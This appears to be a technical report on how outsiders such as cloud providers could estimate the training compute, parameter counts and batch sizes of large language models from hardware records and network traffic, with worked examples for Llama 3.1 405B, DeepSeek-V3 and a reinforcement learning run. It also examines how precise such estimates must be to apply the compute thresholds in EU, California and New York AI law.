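Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers the whole Llama 3.1 family, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. At 400 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, this is 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 17% more than the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta reports for pretraining. Part of the difference is lost time, since Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days and put effective training time at "higher than 90%". Subtracting 10% for lost time leaves 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Attention could explain the remaining 5%, since Meta's total matches the 6 × N × D rule, which omits attention. The chip-hours may also include some work after pretraining.

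An outside observer who assumed 35% utilization would have estimated 3.84 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within about 1% of Meta's figure. The match is mostly luck, because two errors roughly cancelled. The assumed utilization was too low for steady training, and the chip-hours overstated productive time. The full range of 20% to 60% utilization gives 2.2 to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An observer who tracked every change in batch size through pipeline messages, but believed the model had 608 billion parameters, would have estimated training compute at 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Measuring the batch size improves the compute estimate only if the parameter count is reliable. For Llama 3.1 405B, a reasonable guess about utilization would have given a better estimate than an exact batch size with the wrong number of bytes per parameter.

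### A benchmark with measured step times

Nvidia's benchmark is newer than Meta's run and allows a more independent test, because Nvidia measured the step time directly. Nvidia also gives the layout. The largest version uses 2,304 H100s and a batch of 8.26 million tokens. The benchmark runs for only 50 steps on synthetic data, so it has none of the interruptions of a real run.

With 16-bit arithmetic, a step took 17.7 seconds. An observer who knew the parameter count and assumed 35% utilization would estimate a batch of 5.8 million tokens. That is 30% too low, because Nvidia's software reached 50% utilization by the 6 × N rule (54% by Nvidia's own count).

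With 8-bit arithmetic and the same model and batch size, the job took 11.2 seconds per step. An observer who still assumed 16-bit arithmetic would estimate the batch at 3.7 million tokens, less than half its true size. Using the peak 8-bit throughput instead gives 7.4 million, which is 11% too low.

The pipeline count would have been ambiguous here as well. Each replica processed 63 micro-batches per step, and each micro-batch made seven passes through the pipeline, so a middle chip would send 441 messages forward. Seven passes imply 50% utilization. But 441 is also divisible by nine, and nine passes would imply 49 micro-batches, a batch of 6.4 million tokens and 39% utilization, which looks just as plausible. An observer who chose nine would underestimate the batch size by 22%, somewhat less than the 30% error from timing.

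### How well simulators predict step time

Engineers often need to solve the opposite problem, predicting the step period from a known model, batch and layout before they pay for thousands of chips. The accuracy of their predictions suggests how accurate an outsider's estimate could be, since the outsider must work backwards from the period with much less information.

Dividing the number of operations by the peak rate predicts step time poorly. When Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried this in *DistSim* for a small language model on 4 to 16 chips, the predictions were off by 26% on average and by up to 40%. Their simulator times each distinct operation once, on only two servers, and combines the results into a timeline for the whole job, with errors below 4%.

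More recent simulators follow the same pattern, and the most accurate ones rely on measurements of the actual software and hardware:

| Simulator | What it needs besides the model and layout | Error in step time |
|---|---|---|
| RAPID-LLM (2025) | A description of the chips and network | Up to 10.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Timings of individual operations on the same type of cluster | 5% and 9% on average, on two clusters |
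| vTrain, tested in 2026 | Profiles of other jobs on the same cluster | 1.9% on average |
| PrismLLM (2026) | The real training code, running on a few of the same chips | 0.6% on average |

*RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2025) is closest to what an outsider could use. It calculates the time of each operation from the chip's arithmetic and memory limits, then simulates the network. Its largest error against published measurements on A100 chips was 10.4%, across both training and answering queries. *Efficient Fine-Grained GPU Performance Modeling for Distributed Deep Learning of LLM* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models with at most 20 billion parameters on up to 128 chips, so its results are weak evidence about jobs with thousands of chips. PrismLLM, presented in *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (Jia, Xi and colleagues, 2026), was tested on up to 2,048 chips,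 but it needs the training code, which a cloud provider doesn't have for its customers' jobs.

The error figures come from different models and machines, so they aren't strictly comparable. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by testing two simulators on the same jobs. vTrain, which used measured timings, had an average error of 1.9%, while Calculon, which used only formulas, was off by about 9%. The comparison covered only six configurations of one 1.8-billion-parameter model on Huawei's Ascend chips.

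An observer could still use a simulator to improve the guess about utilization, because part of the inefficiency follows from the layout. At the start and end of each step, some pipeline stages have nothing to do. Meta gives the idle time, relative to the working time, as

(p − 1) / (passes × m)

where p is the number of chips in the row and m the number of micro-batches. For Meta's run with 16 stages in the row, eight passes and 16 micro-batches, this is 12%. For Nvidia's benchmark it is under 2%, because each replica works through many more micro-batches. By the 6 × N rule, Nvidia's chips delivered 23% more FLOP per second than Meta's on the same model, and the idle time explains a little under half of that difference. The rest depends on software, network and scale, which an outsider can't read from the layout.

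To estimate the batch size, the observer would simulate many combinations of model, batch size and layout and keep those that match the measured period and traffic. A 10% error in the simulated period would cause an error of about 10% in the batch size if everything else was correct. In practice the error would be larger, because the simulators rely on a known numerical format, a known layout and software that works properly. For example, a job slowed by a forgotten debugging option would look like a job with a larger batch size.

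## Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token uses every parameter. The fourth premise of the inference requires this, but many large models aren't dense. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a small share of the parameters, so the gradient traffic can reflect many times more parameters than the compute does. Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because most of the chips may be generating text and have no gradients to exchange.

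### Total and active parameters

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward part with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that scores every expert for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

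DeepSeek-V3, an unusually well-documented open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In 58 of the model's 61 layers, a router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one more expert processes every token. The layer-by-layer counts in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) give each expert about 44 million parameters, so the experts that the router chooses from hold 654 billion parameters and the rest of the model holds 17 billion. Each token uses about 20 billion parameters in the experts picked for it and most of the other 17 billion.

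The compute per token depends on these 37 billion parameters, but the gradient exchange depends on all 671 billion, because every expert has a gradient by the end of a step. DeepSeek's full batch had 62.9 million tokens, and each token used eight of 256 experts, so the average expert processed about 2 million tokens per step. If an expert exists in several copies, the copies have to combine their gradients.

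The ratio of total to active parameters varies widely between models. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides the compute figures for the first three models in the table. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, provides the figures for that model.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Ratio | Training FLOP per token |
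|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 1 | 2,448 billion |
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 236 billion | 21 billion | 11 | 155 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 | 250 billion |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (2026) | 125 billion | 6 billion | 21 | 40 billion |

The Qwen model also has a table of 51 billion parameters with entries for short sequences of tokens. The model looks up individual entries instead of multiplying by the whole table, so the table adds very little compute. Counting these parameters raises the ratio to 29.

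### DeepSeek-V3 estimated both ways

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with active parameters and 6.0 × 10²⁵ with total parameters. An observer who took the total parameter count from gradient traffic and the token count from the developer would estimate training compute at six times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, when it was about a third of the threshold.

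The hardware-based estimate avoids this error because it doesn't use the parameter count. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips but the same 16-bit peak. At 35% utilization, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the correct parameter-based figure. The usual utilization range of 20% to 60% gives 1.9 to 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, all below the threshold.

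But DeepSeek did most of the multiplications at 8 bits, so an observer who knew this might use the 8-bit peak instead. That would double the estimate, to 1.1 × 10²⁵ at 60% utilization, just over the threshold.

Zhao and colleagues report that the chips delivered 385 trillion FLOP per second, or 38.9% of the 16-bit peak. Multiplying by the chip-hours gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same total as 14.8 trillion tokens at 250 billion FLOP per token. The match is weak evidence, because the throughput was probably calculated from the number of tokens processed. The chip-hours may also have been calculated rather than logged, since DeepSeek's rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, multiplied by 14.8, gives exactly the reported 2.664 million. A provider's records would also include any time lost to failures.

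The batch size estimate is much more sensitive to the parameter count. A step took 19.9 seconds on 2,048 chips, so at the reported throughput it used 1.57 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Dividing by 6 times the 671 billion total parameters gives a batch of 3.9 million tokens, about 16 times too small. Using the 37 billion active parameters instead gives 70.8 million tokens, 13% too high. Ignoring attention raises both estimates slightly, which is why the first is too small by a factor of 16 rather than 18, the ratio of total to active parameters.

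An observer who calculates total compute from this tiny batch still gets the right answer, because the inflated parameter count cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if the batch size comes from another source, such as the developer's declaration. Then 6 × N × B gives 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per step, which would require the chips to run at about 630% of their 16-bit peak. Even their 8-bit peak is less than half the required rate, so the observer would know that either the batch size is wrong or most of the parameters are inactive.

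This comparison also gives an estimate of the active parameters:

active parameters ≈ (G × F × U × T) / (6 × B)

With the correct batch size, assuming a utilization of 20% to 60% gives an estimate of 21 to 64 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-V3, and assuming 35% gives 37 billion. The range is wide, but it rules out a dense model with 671 billion parameters.

### Expert gradients

An observer can work out the total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model from its gradient traffic only if they know how many copies of each part the job keeps. With expert parallelism, chips that hold the same attention parameters usually hold different experts, so the job has fewer copies of each expert than of the other parameters. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes software that combines expert gradients across different groups of chips than it uses for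 the other gradients.

DeepSeek split the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips. With 2,048 chips, an ordinary pipeline has 128 chips per stage. That makes two copies of each expert but 128 copies of the attention parameters, because DeepSeek didn't use tensor parallelism. (DeepSeek's own pipeline design keeps two copies of all parameters, which would double both numbers.)

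Each chip then holds about 0.64 billion expert parameters and 1.07 billion others. The all-reduce factor, 2(d − 1)/d, is 1 for the expert parameters, which have two copies, and almost 2 for the others, which have 128. Each chip therefore sends 0.64 billion values for its experts and 2.12 billion for everything else. More than three quarters of the gradient traffic comes from the non-expert parameters, which make up less than 3% of the model's total.

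An observer who noticed the groups of 128 chips and applied the formula for dense models would estimate 22 billion total parameters, one-thirtieth of the true number. One who noticed only the pairs would assume two replicas of 1,024 chips each and estimate 2.8 trillion, about four times the true number.

The observer has to separate the exchange of attention gradients from the exchange of expert gradients to get the right answer, which should be possible at the network switches. The eight chips in a server hold the same attention parameters, so they can sum those gradients before sending anything to other servers. Each server then exchanges its attention gradients with a group of 16 servers, but its expert gradients with only one other server. Applying the formula to each exchange separately gives 17 billion and 654 billion parameters, which add up to the correct 671 billion.

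In some layouts, model size can't be estimated from gradient traffic. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* gives a 256-chip example with several copies of the attention layers but only one of each expert, so the expert gradients never leave the chip that computes them. If DeepSeek-V3 had used such a layout, an estimate based on its gradient traffic would have been about 17 billion parameters.

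A saved copy of the model would include the missing experts, so an observer could look at traffic to storage. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek's servers use a separate network for storage traffic. The size of a save gives only a rough estimate of the parameter count, because a save may hold only the parameters, at 2 bytes each, or also the optimizer state, which can bring the total to 12 bytes or more per parameter. A server may also save to its own disk, so that the copy never crosses the network.

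### Tokens on their way to the experts

A mixture-of-experts model also produces traffic that a dense model doesn't have. In every layer with experts, an exchange called dispatch sends each token's list of numbers to the chips that hold its experts, and a second exchange, called combine, returns the results. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers, so it has 116 exchanges in the forward pass and another 116 in the backward pass.

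*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* gives the number of values a chip sends in one exchange as roughly

tokens × k × h × (e − 1)/e

where k is the number of experts per token, h the width of the model, and e the number of chips that share the experts. For 4,096 tokens, eight experts, a width of 7,168 and 64 chips, this is 231 million values.

DeepSeek reduced the expert traffic that crosses the network by routing each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the network once for each server, and the chips there pass it on over their internal links. Each value takes 1 byte on the way to the experts (dispatch) and 2 bytes on the way back (combine). Over a whole step, this traffic adds up to at most about 300 gigabytes per chip, compared with roughly 10 gigabytes of gradients.

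Mistaking the token traffic for gradients would therefore make the estimated parameter count far too high. LLMPrism could make this mistake because it labels a pair of chips data-parallel if their flows vary in size, and token traffic also varies in size.

Token traffic continues throughout the forward and backward passes, while gradients typically travel near the end of the step. The pattern of token traffic also changes over time, unlike that of gradient traffic. *MixNet* (2025) measured the training of Mixtral 8×7B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, on 128 chips in a production data center. The amount of data each expert received changed during training, and only a few pairs of chips exchanged large amounts. The differences between experts shrank as training went on, but the traffic between chips remained uneven.

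The step period should still be measurable. In the timings that Zhao and colleagues report, the chips spent about 14 seconds of the 20-second step in a steady phase that overlaps forward and backward work, and about 2 seconds idle because of the pipeline. Token traffic should drop during the idle time and stop during the optimizer update, which took 0.3 seconds. One reading per second would probably show the overall pattern but miss the update.

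### Active parameters from expert traffic

Token traffic grows with the number of experts per token, but in practice the same traffic is consistent with several values of the active share.

In DeepSeek's design, network traffic depends on how many servers a token reaches, not on how many experts it uses on each one. According to the technical report, the model could use up to 13 experts per token with the same traffic. If the experts stayed the same size, that would mean about 50 billion active parameters. Using four experts, each on a different server, would also produce the same traffic, but with only 27 billion active parameters. The actual figure is 37 billion.

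Other software removes the link between traffic and expert choice. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a method that sends all tokens to every server, and each server then keeps the ones its experts need. This raised training speed by about 15% in a job that spread its experts over 16 chips. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) uses a similar exchange when each token uses more experts than there are chips sharing the experts. In both cases, the amount of data sent does not depend on how many experts a token uses.

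To estimate active parameters, an observer needs the total number of experts, even with an exact count of experts per token. Sixty-four chips could hold 64 large experts or 256 small ones with the same total parameters. If each of DeepSeek's 64 chips had held a single expert per layer, a model using eight experts per token would have had about 99 billion active parameters.

Dividing the compute per step by the batch size is therefore more useful, but the batch size has to come from a source other than timing. Pipeline messages can provide it if the observer knows the model's width. The rule for guessing the width from the parameter count doesn't work here, because it assumes a dense model. For 671 billion parameters, it gives a width of 17,900 to 19,300, more than twice the actual 7,168. An observer who used that width would underestimate the batch size by a factor of about 2.6 and overestimate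 the active parameters by the same factor.

The exact size of a pipeline message would again help narrow down the model's width. Since 7,168 is 7 × 1,024, the number of values in the message would be divisible by seven, which leaves 3,584, 7,168 and 14,336 as the likely widths. The token traffic may narrow these down further, because each token travels as a complete list of numbers. Message sizes should therefore be multiples of the list's length, although padding and extra data could hide the pattern.

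Total compute is still the easiest quantity to estimate for a mixture-of-experts model. An observer can recover the total parameter count if every expert has at least two copies and the observer can separate the expert gradients from the rest. Estimating the batch size requires pipeline messages or a declaration, and estimating the active parameter count requires the batch size.

### Generating and training in turn

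Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and a test or another model scores the attempts. Training then makes successful behavior more likely. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for this training, describes a loop in which chips generate attempts, a trainer uses the scored attempts to update the parameters, and the new parameters go back to those chips.

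The generating chips run only the forward pass, so they have no gradients to exchange. If the model's experts are spread across several chips, those chips do send tokens to each other, but *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes the same exchange when a model answers users' queries. In network records, the generating chips may therefore look just like chips running a chatbot service.

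Developers differ in how they divide training and generation among chips. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate groups of chips for training and generation, connected by fast links. According to *ReFlow* (2026), recent systems increasingly use separate groups and run them at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the same chips alternating between the two, with training interrupting generation once enough attempts have accumulated. An observer would then see one group of chips switch between periods with and without gradient traffic.

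This would have mattered little for DeepSeek-V3, because everything after pretraining and the extension to longer texts took about 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. But Erben and colleagues point out that emerging training methods rely heavily on the kind of computation a model does when it answers queries.

### How much compute generation takes

Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, compared with 6 for training on it. If the model trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the total compute. That share rises if the developer discards some attempts without training on them.

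Yao and He published enough detail about a run in October 2026 to check this. They trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on software tasks with four servers, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. One server trained the model and the other three generated attempts. Cycles averaged 22.4 minutes over the 11 steps they report. The system collected 1,393 attempts per cycle and trained on about 1,026, because the model can't learn from a task if every attempt gets the same score.

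The trainer processed about 36.5 million tokens per cycle. At 39 billion FLOP per token, slightly less than the full 40 billion because two layers were frozen, training took 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per cycle. The other servers generated 17,100 tokens per second, or 23 million per cycle. At 12 billion FLOP per token, this took 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a sixth of the total. The generating chips also had to process task descriptions, program output, and guessed tokens that they later rejected. Adding rough estimates for this work brings generation to about a third of the total.

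Generation therefore used 75% of the chips but accounted for only a sixth to a third of the operations. By the same estimates, the generating chips ran at 1% of their 16-bit peak or less, and the training chips averaged about 6% over the whole cycle. Zhao and colleagues explain that generation is so inefficient because a model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip loads a lot of data from memory but does little arithmetic with it.

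A utilization range based on pretraining is clearly unsafe for the hardware-based estimate here. An observer who assumed 35% utilization for all 32 chips would estimate 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per cycle, which is 15 to 20 times too high. Leaving out the generating chips would reduce the estimate to 8.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, still about six times the actual training compute. Larger runs may do better, since this system was small and Yao and He didn't claim it was as efficient as possible.

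Timing doesn't solve the problem. *WAR* (2026) notes that generation often takes most of the time in reinforcement learning and that attempts vary in length. In Yao and He's run, the trainer spent about a quarter of the time waiting for attempts, and cycles lasted 19 to 28 minutes. A long cycle could mean a large batch or a few slow attempts. The run's training chips were all in one server, so a network switch would have recorded none of their gradient traffic.

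### Weight transfers

After each update, the new parameters have to reach the chips that do the generation. If those chips are in other servers, the transfer crosses the network, and its size is the number of parameters sent multiplied by the bytes per parameter. This transfer is easier to interpret than a gradient exchange because it involves no summing and its size has no factor for the number of training replicas.

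In Yao and He's run, each transfer carried about 260 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which implies about 130 billion parameters. The main model has 125 billion, and a part that predicts several tokens ahead has another 4 billion. The transfer left out the table of 51 billion parameters because training didn't change it and every server already had a copy. An observer would have estimated the size of the main model almost exactly but missed more than a quarter of all the parameters.

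The weight transfer took 18.6 seconds on average, or 1.4% of the cycle. Sending the data took less than a second per receiving server, and the rest of the time was spent mostly on collecting, converting and loading the weights. Averaged over the cycle, each receiving server needed less than 0.2 gigabytes per second, which helps explain why bandwidth caps restrict reinforcement learning less than pretraining.

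Much larger models can be transferred even faster. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the AI company Perplexity that updates a trillion-parameter model in 1.3 seconds. A burst this short is easy to miss in a graph of average traffic.

The observer again needs to know the precision. Chips often use 8-bit weights for generation even if the trainer keeps them at 16 bits, and the conversion may happen before or after the transfer. A terabyte of weights could therefore contain a trillion parameters or 500 billion.

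The number of copies also matters, because a job that uses ten copies of the model for generation has to deliver the weights ten times. *When Shards Fly* (2026) compares several ways of doing this. One sends the whole model to every receiver, which keeps only the part it needs, while others send each receiver just its own part. If each copy is split across eight chips, the measured traffic for the same model could be eight times as large with the first method as with the others. Counting the data that enters each server reduces this problem when a copy fits in one server and the software sends the data there only once.

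An observer may not see a weight transfer in smaller jobs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured 27 gigabytes of weights moving between chips in 0.019 seconds over links of the kind found inside servers. Chips that alternate between generation and training don't need to send the weights to a separate group, so the observer would have to rely on their gradient traffic.

The data sent to the trainer could reveal the batch size. In Yao and He's run, the trainer received a record of which experts had processed each token, so that it could use the same ones. The record listed ten experts in each of 48 layers at 2 bytes each, or 960 bytes per token, and a batch of 39 million tokens produced about 37 gigabytes of records. An observer who knew the format could divide the total size of the records by 960 bytes to estimate the number of tokens. Without such records, a token takes up only a few bytes,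 and the batch would be hard to distinguish from other traffic between the servers.

When reinforcement learning uses separate groups of chips for training and generation, the parameter count is the easiest quantity to estimate, and the number of transfers shows how many times the trainer sent out new weights. Estimating the batch size usually requires information from the developer. Total compute is the easiest quantity to estimate in pretraining, but here it is the least certain unless the observer can measure utilization separately on the training chips and the generating chips.

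## Compute thresholds in law and the precision they need

Laws that use training compute set a fixed threshold in FLOP, so a regulator needs to know only whether a model's total exceeds it. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can be good enough if the total is far from the threshold, but a total close to it requires more precision.

### The thresholds and the duties they trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces these duties with fines from 2 August 2026. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission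 can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help determine whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training compute exceeds this amount and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its developer has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission's earlier working paper had proposed 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smallest models among its examples, which came from non-commercial research, were not representative.

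Compute alone doesn't determine a model's legal status. The guidelines give examples of models that use 10²⁴ FLOP but aren't general-purpose, such as models that play chess or predict the weather. An observer who estimated their compute correctly would still need to know what the models do.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a developer above the threshold to publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

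The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both state laws could face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Alston & Bird report that the Justice Department announced a task force for this purpose in January 2026.

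The US government had its own threshold of 10²⁶ from October 2023 until January 2025, when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110. Erben and colleagues describe two other parts of the order. One called for US cloud providers to identify and report foreign customers training highly capable models, and the Commerce Department proposed a rule on this in January 2024. The other required companies to report any cluster with a peak capacity above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, or half as many at 8 bits. An outsider could have checked the cluster threshold by counting chips, without estimating utilization or running time.

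### How the Commission counts compute

The guidelines let developers use either the hardware-based method or an architecture-based one, which for large dense models is the 6 × N × D rule. With either method, developers should believe their estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A reported total of 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore cover true values from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵.

A cloud provider would struggle to meet this standard. If it assumes 35% utilization and the true value is between 20% and 60%, the true total could be anywhere from 43% lower to 71% higher than its estimate. On-chip counters would help, but they include recomputation, which the guidelines exclude. Suppose the counters show 40% utilization, with an error of 4 percentage points, and the chips repeat the whole forward pass. The operations that count could then be as low as 27% of peak, about a third below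 the 40% estimate and just outside the margin.

The Commission also had to guess utilization for two of its own examples. The guidelines assume 50% utilization for a language model that took 370,000 H100 GPU-hours, which gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Even 20% would give 2.6 × 10²³, well above the 10²³ threshold. The same 50% assumption gives about 10²³ FLOP for an image model that took 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, but at 40% utilization that model would fall below the threshold.

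The formula for dense models has a condition that is too loose to be useful. According to a footnote, the number of parameters should be significantly larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For a text of 131,072 tokens, that is about 11,000 parameters, and every large language model has far more. But by Nvidia's count, Llama 3.1 405B needs 2.3 times as much compute as the formula gives for texts of this length, so a developer who trained mostly on long texts could get an estimate outside the 30% margin.

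The guidelines count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Erben and colleagues had recommended this, reasoning that models trained with the same number of FLOP perform almost equally well at different precisions. A job that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and runs faster will therefore reach the threshold sooner. An outside observer who doesn't know the precision has to allow for both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

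### What counts as training

For the 10²⁵ threshold, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic training data also counts unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same logic, the compute used for reinforcement learning attempts that the developer discards probably counts too. Discarded attempts were roughly a quarter of the total in the run that Yao and He described.

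Developers can leave out evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. They can also exclude the training of separate models that score attempts, and of a larger "parent" model whose outputs help train a smaller one.

For the 10²³ threshold, the guidelines use a narrower definition and count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. A developer may therefore need two totals for the same model.

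These rules count compute used to generate private training data towards the threshold, but not compute used to run evaluations or answer customers' questions. An outside observer can't easily apply them, because the network traffic from all three uses may look much the same.

The AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward a model's compute total, and the Commission followed the Act. Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out the generation of reusable synthetic data. They argued that a developer who makes such data shouldn't have a higher total than one who gets the same data from someone else.

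California's law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate private synthetic data for it. Under the Commission's rules, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, but the model might still be below California's threshold.

### An example with 20,000 chips

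Suppose a provider's records show a single pretraining job on 20,000 H100s for sixty days. At the full 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the chips would perform 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20% to 60% utilization, the total is 2.1 to 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That whole range is above the EU's threshold and below California's, so the provider can tell that the job crosses only the EU's threshold without knowing the model's size.

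To stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, the chips would have to average less than 10% of their peak. That would be unusually low for pretraining, since even Beam, with its frequent failures, averaged about 13%, but it would be quite possible in reinforcement learning, where most of the chips may be generating text. At 2% utilization, roughly what Yao and He's system achieved overall, the same 20,000 chips would perform 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in sixty days.

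The comparison with California's threshold is less certain if the job may be using 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak rate. At 60% utilization, the total would then be 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But a job would need 49% of the 8-bit peak to exceed 10²⁶, and published results for H100s are lower. Nvidia's 8-bit benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B reached about 40%, which would give 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP over sixty days. The model is therefore probably below the threshold, but the provider can't rule out that it is above.

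A developer should notify the Commission before its model crosses the threshold. According to the Commission's FAQ, the developer must do so "without delay, and within two weeks at the latest" once it knows that the model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total before pretraining starts, because they reserve chips well in advance. Erben and colleagues expect developers to be reasonably certain roughly one to three weeks before the final pretraining run. The notification should give the compute figure to two significant digits and explain how the developer calculated it.

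There is no traffic to measure at that point, but a provider that knows about the reservation could still make the same calculation. Once training starts, the 20,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 10 days at 60% utilization, or 29 days at 20%. A provider that relied only on compute already used would have to wait 29 days to be sure the run had passed the threshold.

### Above, below or undecided

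An observer can conclude that a job is above the threshold if the lowest plausible compute total exceeds it, and below the threshold if the highest plausible total is under it. Otherwise the observer can't decide.

If an estimate of training compute could be too high or too low by a factor of k, it can't always show whether a model exceeds a legal threshold. The observer can't tell when the estimate lies between the threshold divided by k and the threshold multiplied by k. The EU threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so an error factor of two leaves a fourfold range undecided, from 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

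The table shows the undecided band for the EU's threshold. The last column gives the number of H100s for which it would still be unclear after sixty days whether training had crossed the threshold.

| What the observer knows about the job | Error factor | Undecided estimates (10²⁵ FLOP) | Undecided number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, utilization of 36% to 44% | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 4,400 to 5,400 |
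| 16-bit, utilization of 20% to 60% | 1.7 | 0.6 to 1.7 | 3,300 to 9,800 |
| 16-bit, utilization of 12% to 60% | 2.2 | 0.4 to 2.2 | 3,300 to 16,300 |
| 8-bit or 16-bit, utilization of 12% to 60% | 3.2 | 0.3 to 3.2 | 1,600 to 16,300 |

For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, all the estimates and chip numbers are ten times as large.

The customer with 8,192 H100s falls in the undecided band unless the provider can measure utilization. A counter reading of 40%, with an error of 4 percentage points, would put the job above the EU's threshold. The job would still be above it even if the chips repeated the whole forward pass, because the total would be at least 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

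At 20% to 60% utilization, the method places Llama 3.1 405B clearly above the EU's threshold and below California's. It places DeepSeek-V3 below the EU's threshold if the observer uses the 16-bit peak. Beam's estimated range of 0.5 to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP includes the EU's threshold, so the result is inconclusive. A provider would have had to ask the developer, even though Beam's actual total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP was well below the threshold.

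How often this happens depends on how many models are close to the threshold. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a developer's largest models would pass through the band for 20% to 60% utilization in about nine months, and the widest band in the table in about a year and a half. Smaller developers could reach the band much later, so a regulator would keep seeing undecided cases.

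Changing the threshold would change which models are hard to judge. Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the current one covers too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks. The Commission can adjust the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's law every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether they are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer", which could favor a threshold that outsiders can check easily.

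### One job is not the whole model

The thresholds apply to a model's total compute, but a provider observes individual jobs. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pretraining run through all later development by the same developer. A model's total can therefore pass 10²⁵ FLOP long after release.

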